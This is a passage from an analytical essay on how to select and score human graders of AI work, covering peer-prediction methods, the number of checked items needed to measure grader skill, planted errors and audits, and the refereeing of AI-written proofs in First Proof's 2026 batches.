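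Witkowski's team recommended extremizing the consensus (pushing it away from 50%) because plain averages tend to fall too close to 50%. Here, extremizing worsens the specialist's score. Squaring the odds, for example, moves the consensus from 0.7 to 0.84 and the specialist's score from 0.25 to 0.42.

One item proves little, of course, and a good grader could recover on the next hundred. Whether they do depends on how the others make their mistakes. Take yes-or-no verdicts, and suppose a grader is right with probability *a*, a randomly chosen peer is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

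*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Each extra percentage point of accuracy changes a grader's expected rate of agreement with peers by 2*b* − 1 points, where *b* is the peers' accuracy. The change is positive only if *b* is above one half. Consensus scoring therefore identifies good graders when their peers are right more often than not and graders make their mistakes independently. If peers are right 80% of the time, a grader who is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 74% of items, and one who is right 70% of the time agrees on 62%. If peers are right only 40% of the time, the figures are 42% and 46%, so the worse grader gets the better score.

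A panel of competent generalists will usually pass the 50% test, but plausible errors mean that their mistakes are not independent. For example, a panel might grade 100 proofs. On 90 of them, each generalist is right 80% of the time and a specialist 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The other ten contain a plausible error that every generalist misses and the specialist catches. On average, the specialist is then right on 91 proofs and each generalist on 72. But the specialist agrees with a given generalist on only 67% of proofs, while two generalists agree on 71%. With these accuracy rates, the specialist scores lower on similarity than the generalists once more than about 6% of the proofs contain such an error.

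In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested five peer-based scores, including proxy and surrogate scores, on 14 datasets of real judgments. For each question, they averaged the answers of the top-scoring 10% of participants, or of the top ten if that was more people. The table compares the result with a plain average of everyone's answers for four of the datasets. On this scale, answering 50% every time would give 0.5.

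| Questions | How often the majority was right | Brier score, everyone | Brier score, people chosen by peer scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 92% | 0.174 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| US state capitals | 58% | 0.452 | 0.326 to 0.459 |
| Skin lesions | 68% | 0.441 | 0.429 to 0.451 |
| Prices of artworks | 62% | 0.473 | 0.522 to 0.536 |

Selecting people by peer scores cut the error by more than half on the forecasts, made almost no difference on skin lesions, and produced a group that did worse on art prices than answering 50% every time. The majority's record doesn't fully explain these differences, since four of the five scores helped with state capitals, where the majority did worst. Still, the method's best results come from a tournament in which the majority was right on 90% to 96% of questions. An organizer can't check whether the majority of a grading panel is that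 accurate without the outcomes that the method is supposed to replace.

Wang and colleagues advise caution when forecasters discuss their answers beforehand or are machines trained on similar data with similar methods. The second warning would apply to a panel of automated graders.

### Correcting for the peers' mistakes

Surrogate scoring allows for possible bias among peers. Each grader still reports only a verdict or a probability. The organizer randomly picks another grader's verdict on the same item, uses it as a stand-in for the truth, and adjusts the score for how often such verdicts are wrong.

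Let *e*₁ be the chance that a peer calls a valid proof faulty, and *e*₀ the chance that a peer calls a faulty proof valid. Let *S*(*p*, 1) be the squared error of the grader's probability *p* if the proof is valid, and *S*(*p*, 0) the squared error if it is faulty. With the formula that Liu and Chen (2018) give in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, the score when the peer says "valid" is

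[(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*p*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*p*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

and when the peer says "faulty" it is

[(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*p*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*p*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Suppose peers wrongly accept 20% of faulty proofs and wrongly reject 10% of valid ones. The specialist who said 0.2 has a squared error of 0.64 if the proof is valid and 0.04 if it is faulty. The formulas give 0.726 when the peer says "valid" and −0.131 when the peer says "faulty". For a faulty proof of the ordinary kind, the peer says "valid" 20% of the time, so the expected score is

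0.2 × 0.726 − 0.8 × 0.131 = 0.04

That is the specialist's true squared error, recovered without anyone knowing that the proof was faulty.

Now suppose the proof contains a plausible error, and peers accept it as often as they accept valid proofs, which is 90% of the time. The expected score becomes

0.9 × 0.726 − 0.1 × 0.131 = 0.64

The specialist would get the same score for doubting a valid proof. The correction uses an average error rate, so it can't help on items where the peers' error rate is far above average.

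The organizer also has to estimate the error rates without outcomes. Liu and Chen do this by giving each item to three people. If a share *v* of the proofs is valid and people err independently, the shares of items on which one, two or three randomly chosen graders all say "valid" are

*v*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *v*)*e*₀

*v*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *v*)*e*₀²

*v*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *v*)*e*₀³

The organizer can count all three shares and solve for the three unknowns, but must also know whether most of the proofs are valid. Otherwise, honest verdicts look the same as verdicts from graders who have all swapped "valid" and "faulty".

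The squares and cubes are correct only if the graders' errors are independent. Suppose 60 of 100 proofs are valid, 30 have obvious faults, and 10 have faults that fool every grader. Every grader then calls the same 70 proofs valid and the other 30 faulty. All three shares are 0.7, and the only solution is that 70% of the proofs are valid and no grader makes mistakes. In fact, the graders accept a quarter of the faulty proofs. A specialist who joined them and caught the 10 faults they missed would appear to be wrong about all 10.

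Shared mistakes may have skewed one of Liu and Chen's tests. For people judging skin lesions, the method estimated the two error rates at 13% and 29%, when the true rates were 29% and 43%. Shared mistakes would make the estimates too low, as they were here, although the dataset was small. The estimates for state capitals were all within four percentage points of the true rates.

Surrogate scoring has the best theoretical guarantee of these methods as a basis for pay. Liu and Chen prove that honesty is a grader's best strategy even if the other graders are dishonest, as long as the others' reports still carry some information. The proof requires many graders and items, and it assumes that each grader's error rates and strategy stay the same across items. That assumption fails for a grader who is reliable except when the prose is polished.

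### Paying people to predict other people

In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and his co-authors proposed in 2021, the organizer randomly divides forecasters into groups. Everyone reports a probability, and the organizer pays each group according to how close its median is to another group's. Forecasters have a reason to report honestly if they expect the other group to be honest and to come close to the truth. Collusion is harder than in a scheme that matches individuals, because one person can't move a median much.

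For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,284 participants online for ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to flat pay, payment for real accuracy or reciprocal scoring. Lehmann reports that reciprocal scoring led to significantly more accurate forecasts than flat pay. The forecasts were slightly less accurate than with payment for real accuracy, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants under reciprocal scoring also spent about as much time and consulted about as many sources as those paid for real accuracy.

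However, the researchers told participants that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, not one another's. Lehmann points out that this is closer to proxy scoring, with an unusually good proxy, than to reciprocal scoring between equals. It also depends on somebody having already used outcomes to find the superforecasters. A grading panel with a reference group of that quality would already have solved most of the problem of selecting graders.

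Self-resolving markets apply a similar idea to forecasts that people make in sequence. The market closes at a random moment and pays most traders according to how close they came to the final forecast, which is made by someone who has seen all the earlier ones. This encourages honesty if later traders know more than earlier ones. A specialist can do well if later traders believe their forecast, but a bare "0.2" after a run of 0.9s may look like a mistake.

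The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is the only method here that can favor a minority answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People score higher when their predictions are accurate and when their answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Honesty is the best strategy only if people start from the same background beliefs and revise them in the same way, and if the others are honest too.

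Suppose the three generalists call the proof valid and each predict that 5% of graders will call it faulty. The specialist calls it faulty and predicts 25%, knowing that the gap is easy to miss. The average prediction is 10%, but 25% of the graders said "faulty", so the specialist gets a good score for an answer that was more common than predicted. However, a grader who wrongly rejects a valid proof, and who knows that colleagues will disagree, can submit the same answer and prediction and get the same score. The original method also needs far more than four people, because it compares predictions with the actual frequencies of answers.

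Choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted has proved useful for combining opinions on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. There is less support for ranking people with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards such answers. In Liu and Chen's tests, its scores generally did not track participants' true performance.

Lehmann describes a different problem with most experiments on whether the method makes people honest. The researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most but did not explain the scoring. In one of these experiments, people who really had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings. People asked hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they also received the message about honesty. This is good evidence that the message works. But the generalists who accept the faulty proof are already being honest, so a method that only makes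 people more sincere won't help them find the error.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind in 2025 and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them in practice yet.

### Students grading students

The test that most resembles a grading panel comes from university courses in which students grade one another's work. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) asked whether scoring graders against one another could identify the students who graded well. They used simulated classes and nearly 11,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course.

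Most of the elaborate methods ranked graders poorly. Squared distance from the average grade, which is essentially proxy scoring, was among the best methods in both the simulations and the real data. In the simulations, its correlation with true accuracy became almost perfect as the number of assignments grew.

The setup behind both results favored the consensus. The simulation gave each student a separate random bias, so the class had no shared bias. In the real data, Burrell and Schoenebeck treated each submission's final grade as the correct one. Instructors set some of those grades, but an algorithm that took peer grades into account set others. Students close to the consensus therefore looked accurate partly because peer grades had helped determine some of the "correct" grades.

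The method that ranked student graders best was also easy to exploit. If the class average is usually 7 out of 10, a student who thinks a submission deserves 3 will tend to score better as a grader by reporting 5. In the simulations, students who hedged like this rose in the ranking whether or not others did the same. A more complex method, which compares pairs of graders using a statistical model of their bias and reliability, removed nearly all the gain from such tactics but ranked graders less well. Burrell and Schoenebeck also warn that students might learn to coordinate by grading on surface features, such as typos or the quality of the introduction, which take less effort to judge than the whole submission.

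Experiments with real payments give some reason to worry that graders scored against one another will report falsely. In one that Lehmann describes, online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other people's. They quickly settled on false reports that paid better than true ones, while a control group with fixed pay was more truthful. But the game made coordination unusually easy, and honest reporting took no effort, so fixed pay might do worse on a task as demanding as checking a legal memo.

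### Replication Markets

An organizer who can check a few items doesn't have to rely on consensus alone. In Replication Markets, a project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, participants judged whether findings in the social and behavioral sciences would hold up if the research were repeated. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes the project when it had completed the first 500 of more than 6,000 planned claims. Other teams planned to test roughly 4% of all the claims, about 100 with new data and about 150 with existing data.

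For each batch of claims, participants first answered a survey on their own and then traded in a market. Since replication results would take about a year, the organizers used surrogate scores to award monthly prizes for the surveys, and participation rose. They also combined the survey answers, giving more weight to people with better surrogate scores, and found that the combined answers correlated strongly with market prices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, without outcomes, they could say little about whether the scores had found the best experts. Because the surveys and markets drew on the same pool of people, shared mistakes could also explain the agreement.

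There was reason to expect some shared mistakes. In four earlier projects, prediction markets gave the actual replication result a probability above 50% for 73% of 104 studies. Those forecasts were much better than chance, but they are a weaker proxy for the truth than the Good Judgment Project's majority.

For the markets, Liu and colleagues describe a solution that does not use the consensus as a stand-in at all. The organizer gives every claim some chance of a replication, pays traders only on the claims that somebody replicates, and divides each payoff by that chance. If a claim has a 5% chance, a trade that would normally earn $1 earns $20 when a replication takes place and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is

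0.05 × $20 = $1

so a trader has the same reason to be accurate as if every claim were certain to get a replication. Each claim needs a chance above zero, or traders could ignore it.

A grading panel could do the same with random audits, if the audits are good enough to catch what ordinary graders miss. The specialist who doubted the faulty proof would then lose nothing by disagreeing with the other three. But pay would depend more on luck, because a grader could be right many times before an audit covered one of those items. It is also unclear whether peer scores are worth keeping alongside the audits. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite a theoretical analysis of peer grading by Alice Gao and her co-authors, in which adding peer-based payments to random checks increased the number of checks needed to keep graders honest.

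## How many checked items an accuracy record needs

The argument's second premise is that each judge answers enough comparable items to distinguish skill from luck. The Good Judgment Project did this with seasons of about nine months and more than 100 questions each. A panel that gives pass-or-fail grades will often need more items than that, and it has to find the right answers first.

### How stable forecasting records are

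Researchers can estimate how much of a record is skill by splitting it in two and correlating the scores from each half. Pure luck would give a correlation near 0, and pure skill would give 1. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the records of 515 forecasters, with an average of 21.5 questions in each half. They found a correlation of 0.74 using scores that accounted for differences in question difficulty. An earlier analysis of the same data found 0.75.

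Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to work out how a test's reliability changes with its length. If scores on any two single questions have a correlation of *r*, records of *k* questions each have a correlation of

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Setting *k* to 21.5 and the result to 0.75 gives

*r* = 0.75 / (21.5 − 20.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.12

On a single question, only about 12% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between forecasters. The correlation between records rises to 0.58 with ten questions and 0.93 with 100.

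The formula assumes that every question measures the same skill equally well, that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, and that people's skill stays the same. Random halves come close to meeting the last condition because both cover the same period, but different seasons do not. Forecasters' ranks correlated at only 0.37 between the project's second and third seasons, and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. Other things may have lowered these figures, such as the rule that anyone who skipped a question received the median score for it. But Atanasov and Himmelstein take the drop as a sign that measurements of skill become less reliable with time.

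These conditions may be harder to meet in grading. If ten memos from the same AI model contain the same kind of mistake, a grader who happens to know about it can get all ten right with one piece of knowledge. New models may also make different mistakes from old ones, so a grader's record could go out of date quickly. The figure of 0.12 depends on the people as well as the questions. It would be lower for a panel whose members are about equally good, because luck would account for more of the differences between their scores.

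### Pass-or-fail grades

A right-or-wrong verdict also gives the organizer less information about a grader than a probability does. Suppose graders are right 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of them are between 75% and 85%. A single verdict, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Differences between graders account for 0.05², or 0.0025, of that. The correlation between the scores of two verdicts from the same grader is therefore 0.0025 / 0.16, or about 0.016, an eighth of the forecasting figure.

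The table shows the correlation that the formula predicts between two records of the same length.

| Items in each record | Forecasting questions | Grades, if accuracy varies by 10 points | Grades, if accuracy varies by 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

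In the last column, graders need 189 items to reach the 0.75 that forecasters reached with 21.5 questions.

Even a short record helps an organizer choose better graders. If an organizer tests 1,000 such graders on 20 items each, about 21 will get a perfect score, which is close to the share in the tournament's top 2%. Assuming a roughly bell-shaped spread of ability, their true accuracy will average about 85%. Graders picked at random would average 80%, and the 20 most accurate graders average about 90%.

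A short record says much less about any one person. For a grader who is right on 16 of 20 items, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.175

or about 17 points either way, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. To tell an 80% grader from a 90% grader, an organizer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² = 196

items for each. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900. Fewer will do if both people grade the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. In the best case, where the better grader gets everything right that the other does, about 75 are enough.

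Overall accuracy, like agreement, can mislead when most of the work is sound. If 10% of items are faulty, a record of 200 items includes only about 20 faulty ones, so the organizer's estimate of the grader's catch rate (the share of faulty items the grader flags) is about as imprecise as the estimate in the 20-item example.

Choosing the best of many records adds a further risk, because a record can look good by luck. *The copier line*, a recent analysis, compares entries in ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, with the market prices that entrants received. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for running so many tests at once. Without such a correction, about 26 would pass a 5% test by luck even if all 527 were exactly as good as the price.

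### Why right answers are the scarce input

At *GDPval*'s pace of more than an hour per comparison, grading 200 items takes a person at least five working weeks. That is expensive but affordable. Finding 200 items with answers the organizer can trust is harder. All the candidates in a field can grade the same set, but *GDPval*'s 220 graded tasks include only five per occupation.

Errors in the checked answers increase the number of items needed. The table shows how many it takes to tell the 80% grader from the 90% grader when those errors are unrelated to the graders' own.

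| Share of answers that are wrong | Measured accuracy of the two graders | Items needed for each grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 10% | 74% and 82% | about 420 |
| 30% | 62% and 66% | about 2,250 |

An organizer whose answers are wrong 30% of the time would therefore gain more by correcting two-thirds of those errors than by collecting five times as many items.

### Planted items

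The most direct way to get items with known answers is to create them. The organizer takes a sound piece of work, puts an error in it and mixes it with the ordinary items without telling the graders. The organizer can choose how many faulty items to include, so a record of 200 could have 100 faulty and 100 sound ones.

Some projects test annotators against known answers only during recruitment. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes an evaluation of Russian-language AI models in which prospective annotators took an exam. When an annotator's score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor from the field read the annotator's comments to judge how serious the discrepancy was. This review gives some protection against errors in the reference answers. But people who know they are taking an exam may work more carefully than they will later, which is a reason to mix items with known answers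 into their regular work without telling them.

An experiment with AI graders shows how hard results from planted errors can be to interpret. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of an AI-written project on earthquake data and put a different error in each. Seven AI models then graded every copy three times against a rubric with 26 criteria. The unchanged version averaged 95%. A copy that used random numbers and described them as downloaded data averaged 14%, because six models gave it zero and the seventh gave it 100%. The copies with the other six errors still averaged between 90% and 95%. Those errors included a false headline result and a claim to measure cause and effect with a model that could show only an association.

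The graders may have noticed more than one of the seven errors. The rubric gave an automatic zero for generated data, but the other errors could lower only the marks for the criteria they affected. The 26 criteria shared 108 marks, so each was worth about 4% on average, and a grader could notice an error and still give a high score. The same grader's marks for the same project also varied by almost 4 percentage points on average between repeated gradings. An organizer who scores graders on planted errors should ask them to name the fault rather than rely on the total mark.

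A more basic problem is that planted errors may be unlike real ones. Alexander removed an adjustment for latitude from the statistical model but left the description of it in the paper. A grader could find this error by comparing the paper with the code. If an AI system had wrongly decided that no adjustment was necessary, the paper and code might have matched, and only someone who understood the subject would have noticed the mistake. A grader's catch rate could therefore be much higher on planted errors than on real ones.

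Organizers could instead reuse real mistakes from past work, but only those that somebody had already found. The "sound" versions may also contain errors that nobody has noticed, and a grader who correctly reported one would lose points.

### Cooke's seed questions

Roger Cooke's 1991 "classical method" weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, which the organizer knows the answers to but the experts do not. In the usual version, experts give a median and a 90% interval for each unknown quantity. Their weight depends on calibration (whether the true values fall inside the intervals as often as they should) and on how narrow the intervals are.

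The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. Suppose that on ten seed questions, one expert's intervals miss the true value twice, once on each side, and the other eight values fall evenly above and below the medians. The standard formula gives this expert a calibration score of 0.83. Another expert misses four times, twice on each side, and scores 0.10. If their intervals are equally narrow, the first expert gets about eight times the weight of the second.

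With ten questions, that difference could easily be luck. An expert whose intervals miss 30% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer of the ten and a 35% chance of missing four or more.

Seed questions for a grading panel don't have to be whole pieces of AI work, so an organizer could, for example, ask tax accountants about thresholds and rates and collect dozens of answers in an hour. But someone who knows the rates may still overlook a wrong assumption in a long memo. In two forecasting samples, overconfidence on political-knowledge quizzes correlated only about 0.15 with forecasting error. This is only indirect evidence about Cooke's method, because the quizzes used true-or-false questions instead of intervals.

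### Deep checks of a random sample

Random audits like those in Replication Markets can also build accuracy records, if the organizer pays for a thorough examination of a few of the panel's ordinary items. Graders predict the results before they know which items the organizer will pick. *Part 1 amplifying generalist research via forecasting models* describes such an experiment, in which forecasters predicted what the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would conclude about the accuracy of historical claims. She evaluated only a random subset of the claims, and the organizers could make the chance of selection as low as they liked, so her time did not limit how many claims the forecasters could assess.

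A grading panel can ask graders to predict what a thorough review of a memo would conclude. That question will sometimes have an outcome, whereas "is this memo good?" may never have one. This method also tests graders on the errors that AI systems actually make, in the proportions in which they occur.

The share of faulty items in a sample affects how often a panel's flags are correct. For *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), one of the authors checked 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, and found errors in 190. A panel of AI models caught 97.4% of the faulty translations, and 64.5% of the translations it flagged were faulty, which implies that it also flagged about a third of the sound ones. The sample deliberately included many useful test cases, so it does not show how common errors are. If 10% of translations were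 faulty, and the panel still flagged the same shares of faulty and sound translations, about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

The main drawback of random checks is that they build a record slowly. If the organizer checks 5% of items, a grader has to complete 4,000 to get a record of 200. At an hour per item, that takes about two years of full-time work. Graders may also learn to predict the reviewer's preferences, and an error that the reviewer misses will still count as sound work. It probably makes sense to use planted items for most of the record and a smaller number of random checks to test whether graders who catch planted errors also find real ones.

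### Credentials as a substitute

Building such a record is slow and expensive, so most organizers rely on experience and interviews. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) recruited 137 experts for *The AI Productivity Index*, which tests AI models on work from banking, consulting, law and medicine. The experts averaged more than seven years of experience. Each had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes and then a paid assessment of one to two hours, and the organizers later removed people who performed poorly. The assessment tested how well people could write tasks and marking criteria, which was the job they were applying for, because an AI model did the grading. Writing tasks and criteria is a different skill from telling good answers from bad.

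In forecasting, credentials are weak predictors of accuracy. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed and in their own analysis, scores on political-knowledge tests had correlations of 0.10 to 0.24 with accuracy. Education had a correlation of 0.13 among volunteers in a later tournament and 0.03 among paid online workers. The h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers, was uncorrelated with accuracy in one study of medical forecasts and had a correlation of 0.15 in another. Physicians who worked on a clinical trial predicted its results no better than outside observers.

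Fame may even be a bad sign. In Tetlock's early study of political experts, those whom the media and policymakers consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). This is a reason to doubt Forum AI's use of public reputation as a strong signal, at least for tasks that involve predicting events.

The Spearman–Brown reasoning implies that a person's score on one past question correlates at √(0.12 × 0.75), or about 0.30, with their accuracy on 21.5 others from the same period. A single checked forecast would then predict accuracy better than any of these credentials.

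Short tests of reasoning predict forecasting accuracy better than credentials do. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of about 0.67 between 1,194 people's results on a set of such tests and their later accuracy on 36 forecasting questions. In a study of 170 people, the full set took 103 minutes and had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy, while a 17-minute selection had a correlation of 0.61. One of the most informative tests measures whether people treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10. The tests generally revealed more about low scorers than high scorers, so they are more useful for screening out weak forecasters than for finding the best.

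*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variance in forecasting accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters. The test includes some real forecasting questions, so part of the score is a short accuracy record.

A similar test for graders could save a lot of time. Its designers would first need reliable accuracy records for a large group of graders to find out which tasks predict good grading, but they wouldn't need such records for every new applicant.

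### Skilled amateurs and professional analysts

The best-known argument against credentials is the claim, reported in a 2013 newspaper column, that skilled amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022) examines the unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues that people usually cite for this claim. In that study, the Good Judgment Project's best method had an error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' prediction market, which scored 0.23.

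The comparison was uneven because the two groups combined their forecasts differently. The project used a weighting formula like the one for its team polls, while the analysts traded in a market that apparently had little activity. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by the same research group, puts the amateurs' advantage at 10% in a fair comparison, a difference that was not statistically significant. A plain average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

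In the discussion below the 2022 review, readers raised two further objections. The first was that the study may understate what elite forecasters can do, because the project's forecasts came mostly from ordinary participants. A representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. The second was that the study may understate what analysts can do, because they may not have been experts on the questions they answered. For example, a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

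A study of 217 forecasting problems about infectious disease is easier to interpret. According to IFP, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they may have been better forecasters than most of their colleagues.

IFP also gives a practical reason to use forecasters. Even if the best expert in a field is very good, a policymaker may have no way to identify that person, whereas forecasters have public scores. The policymaker may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. This argument is good where such scores exist. On most grading panels, neither generalists nor specialists have them, so the argument supports building accuracy records but doesn't yet favor either group.

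Grading may also require knowledge that forecasting does not. Someone can forecast whether a government will fall by looking up how often similar governments have fallen and following the news, but to grade a proof they have to understand whether each step follows from the last. IFP accepts that people without deep expertise would mostly not even understand the question in research mathematics.

The forecasting studies can't show how much knowledge is enough, because few of them included people with very little. Good Judgment Project volunteers needed a bachelor's degree. In Tetlock's early study, the "dilettantes" who matched the specialists were PhDs outside their own area, and undergraduates did far worse, according to one comment on technicalities and Misha_Yagudin's review. Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate the statistical problem with a hypothetical tournament open only to people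 with an IQ above 140. IQ would probably correlate only weakly with accuracy there, even if it mattered a great deal in the wider population. Weak correlations among educated volunteers are therefore a reason not to rank qualified graders by their credentials, but they don't justify letting someone grade a proof they can't follow.

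## Long and specialized items, and whether grading skill carries across them

The argument's third premise is that people who graded past items well will also grade new ones well. Tournament forecasters all chose from one list of short questions, and an educated volunteer could attempt any of them. But some AI outputs are so long and specialized that only a handful of people can grade them. An organizer then has few graders to choose from and little basis for comparing them.

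### First Proof's second batch

Research mathematics is an extreme case. First Proof tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In February 2026, the organizers posted a first batch of ten problems online and left the grading to informal discussion. Some solutions proved nearly impossible to vet, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. The organizers therefore arranged formal grading for the second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*.

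The ten problems ranged from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, and each had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran four AI systems on them: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls AI models many times and checks their answers. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One harness produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions to grade, each up to 12 pages long.

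The people who wrote each problem suggested mathematicians who knew the field well enough to referee. After several rounds of invitations, the organizers had three referees for each problem, or 30 in all, who met at Harvard for two days in June. The solutions carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees did not know which system had written each one. The editors assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgments.

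A referee could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Correctness counted most. A correct and comprehensible solution received at least "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or lacked citations.

Some referees were unsure where the boundaries lay, so the editors gave them a rule for solutions with a mathematical error or gap. Revisions counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge could fix the problem and that nobody would need to review the fix. Otherwise they counted as major. An editorial board then read the reports and chose a single verdict for each solution.

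The board passed 17 solutions, rating 5 as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions. It asked for major revisions to 3 others and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, solved six (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

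### How often the referees agreed

The editors' written summaries show how the referees' recommendations compared for 24 of the 39 solutions, and the referees were unanimous on 22 of those. For the other 15, the summaries describe the referees' comments but don't give every referee's verdict. From the summaries alone, the rate of unanimity could be anywhere from 56% (22 of 39) to 95% (37 of 39).

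In both recorded disagreements, the referees agreed on whether the solution should pass but differed on which verdict to give. One referee called a solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, and the other asked for minor revisions. The referees for Problem 8 debated whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions. The solution cited the literature for a fact that does not appear there, and the referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

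There are several reasons to be cautious about this agreement. Twelve of the 22 unanimous verdicts were rejections, and some were easy because two of the solutions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. The referees worked in the same place and could talk to one another. The problem's authors had also suggested them, so they may have shared a view of what a good proof looks like. One referee for Problem 2 complained that a solution did not cite the referee's own paper, which suggests the problem's author was among its graders.

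Abouzaid and colleagues report that reviewers often found the AI solutions detailed on routine steps but vague on the hardest ones. At those steps, the solutions appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the result. One solution to Problem 8 was generally clear but covered the most important step in a single vague paragraph.

An error in Problem 5 shows how much a grader may need to know. The problem is to determine whether a system has at most one stable long-run pattern of behavior. The system follows an equation like the one for heat spreading along a rod, with random disturbances added. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer, presented as a complete proof, cited a theorem at the step labeled the "key point" as if it held for every starting state. The theorem holds only for "almost every" starting state, which in mathematics allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.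 Dealing with those exceptions was the hard part of the problem.

All three referees rejected the solution. The editors thought the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". Their opinion is informed, but they did not test it by showing the solution to non-experts.

### Ten pools of three

First Proof had 30 referees, but in practice they formed ten separate pools of three, which greatly reduces what an organizer can gain by selecting the best graders. In the earlier example, where graders were right 80% of the time on average, the 20 most accurate of 1,000 averaged about 90%. The best of three would average about 84%, even if the organizer knew which one was best.

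The organizer would also struggle to find out. Each referee in the second batch graded at most four solutions, so it would take at least 50 batches for one referee to grade 200. At roughly the current pace of one batch every four months, that would take more than 16 years.

The third batch, in October 2026, had the same basic structure. Thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems, this time with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale, which ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. Submitting nothing scored 0, which was better than the score for a badly wrong proof. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven.

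Separate scores keep a referee's irritation at bad writing out of the grade for correctness. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, for example. But the scores don't make it easy to compare batches. OpenAI's result rose from five problems passed in June, by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to seven in October. A better model probably explains the rise, but the grades alone can't rule out easier problems or more lenient referees. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists no system that had run unchanged in June. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the new problems as well would have helped to separate progress from a change in difficulty or grading.

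### Telling a harsh grader from weak work

The same difficulty arises whenever separate panels grade separate items. Suppose two graders mark legal memos out of 10, and each sees the work of a different AI system. Their average marks are:

| | Memos from system X | Memos from system Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader 1 | 6 | not graded |
| Grader 2 | not graded | 4 |

A simple model treats each average as the quality of the work, *q*, minus the severity of the grader, *s*:

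*q*ₓ − *s*₁ = 6

*q*ᵧ − *s*₂ = 4

Subtracting one from the other gives

(*q*ₓ − *q*ᵧ) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) = 2

System Y's memos could be two points worse, or the second grader could be two points harsher. System Y's memos could even be better, if the second grader is harsh enough. It doesn't help to have each grader mark more memos from the same system, because the new marks are ambiguous in the same way.

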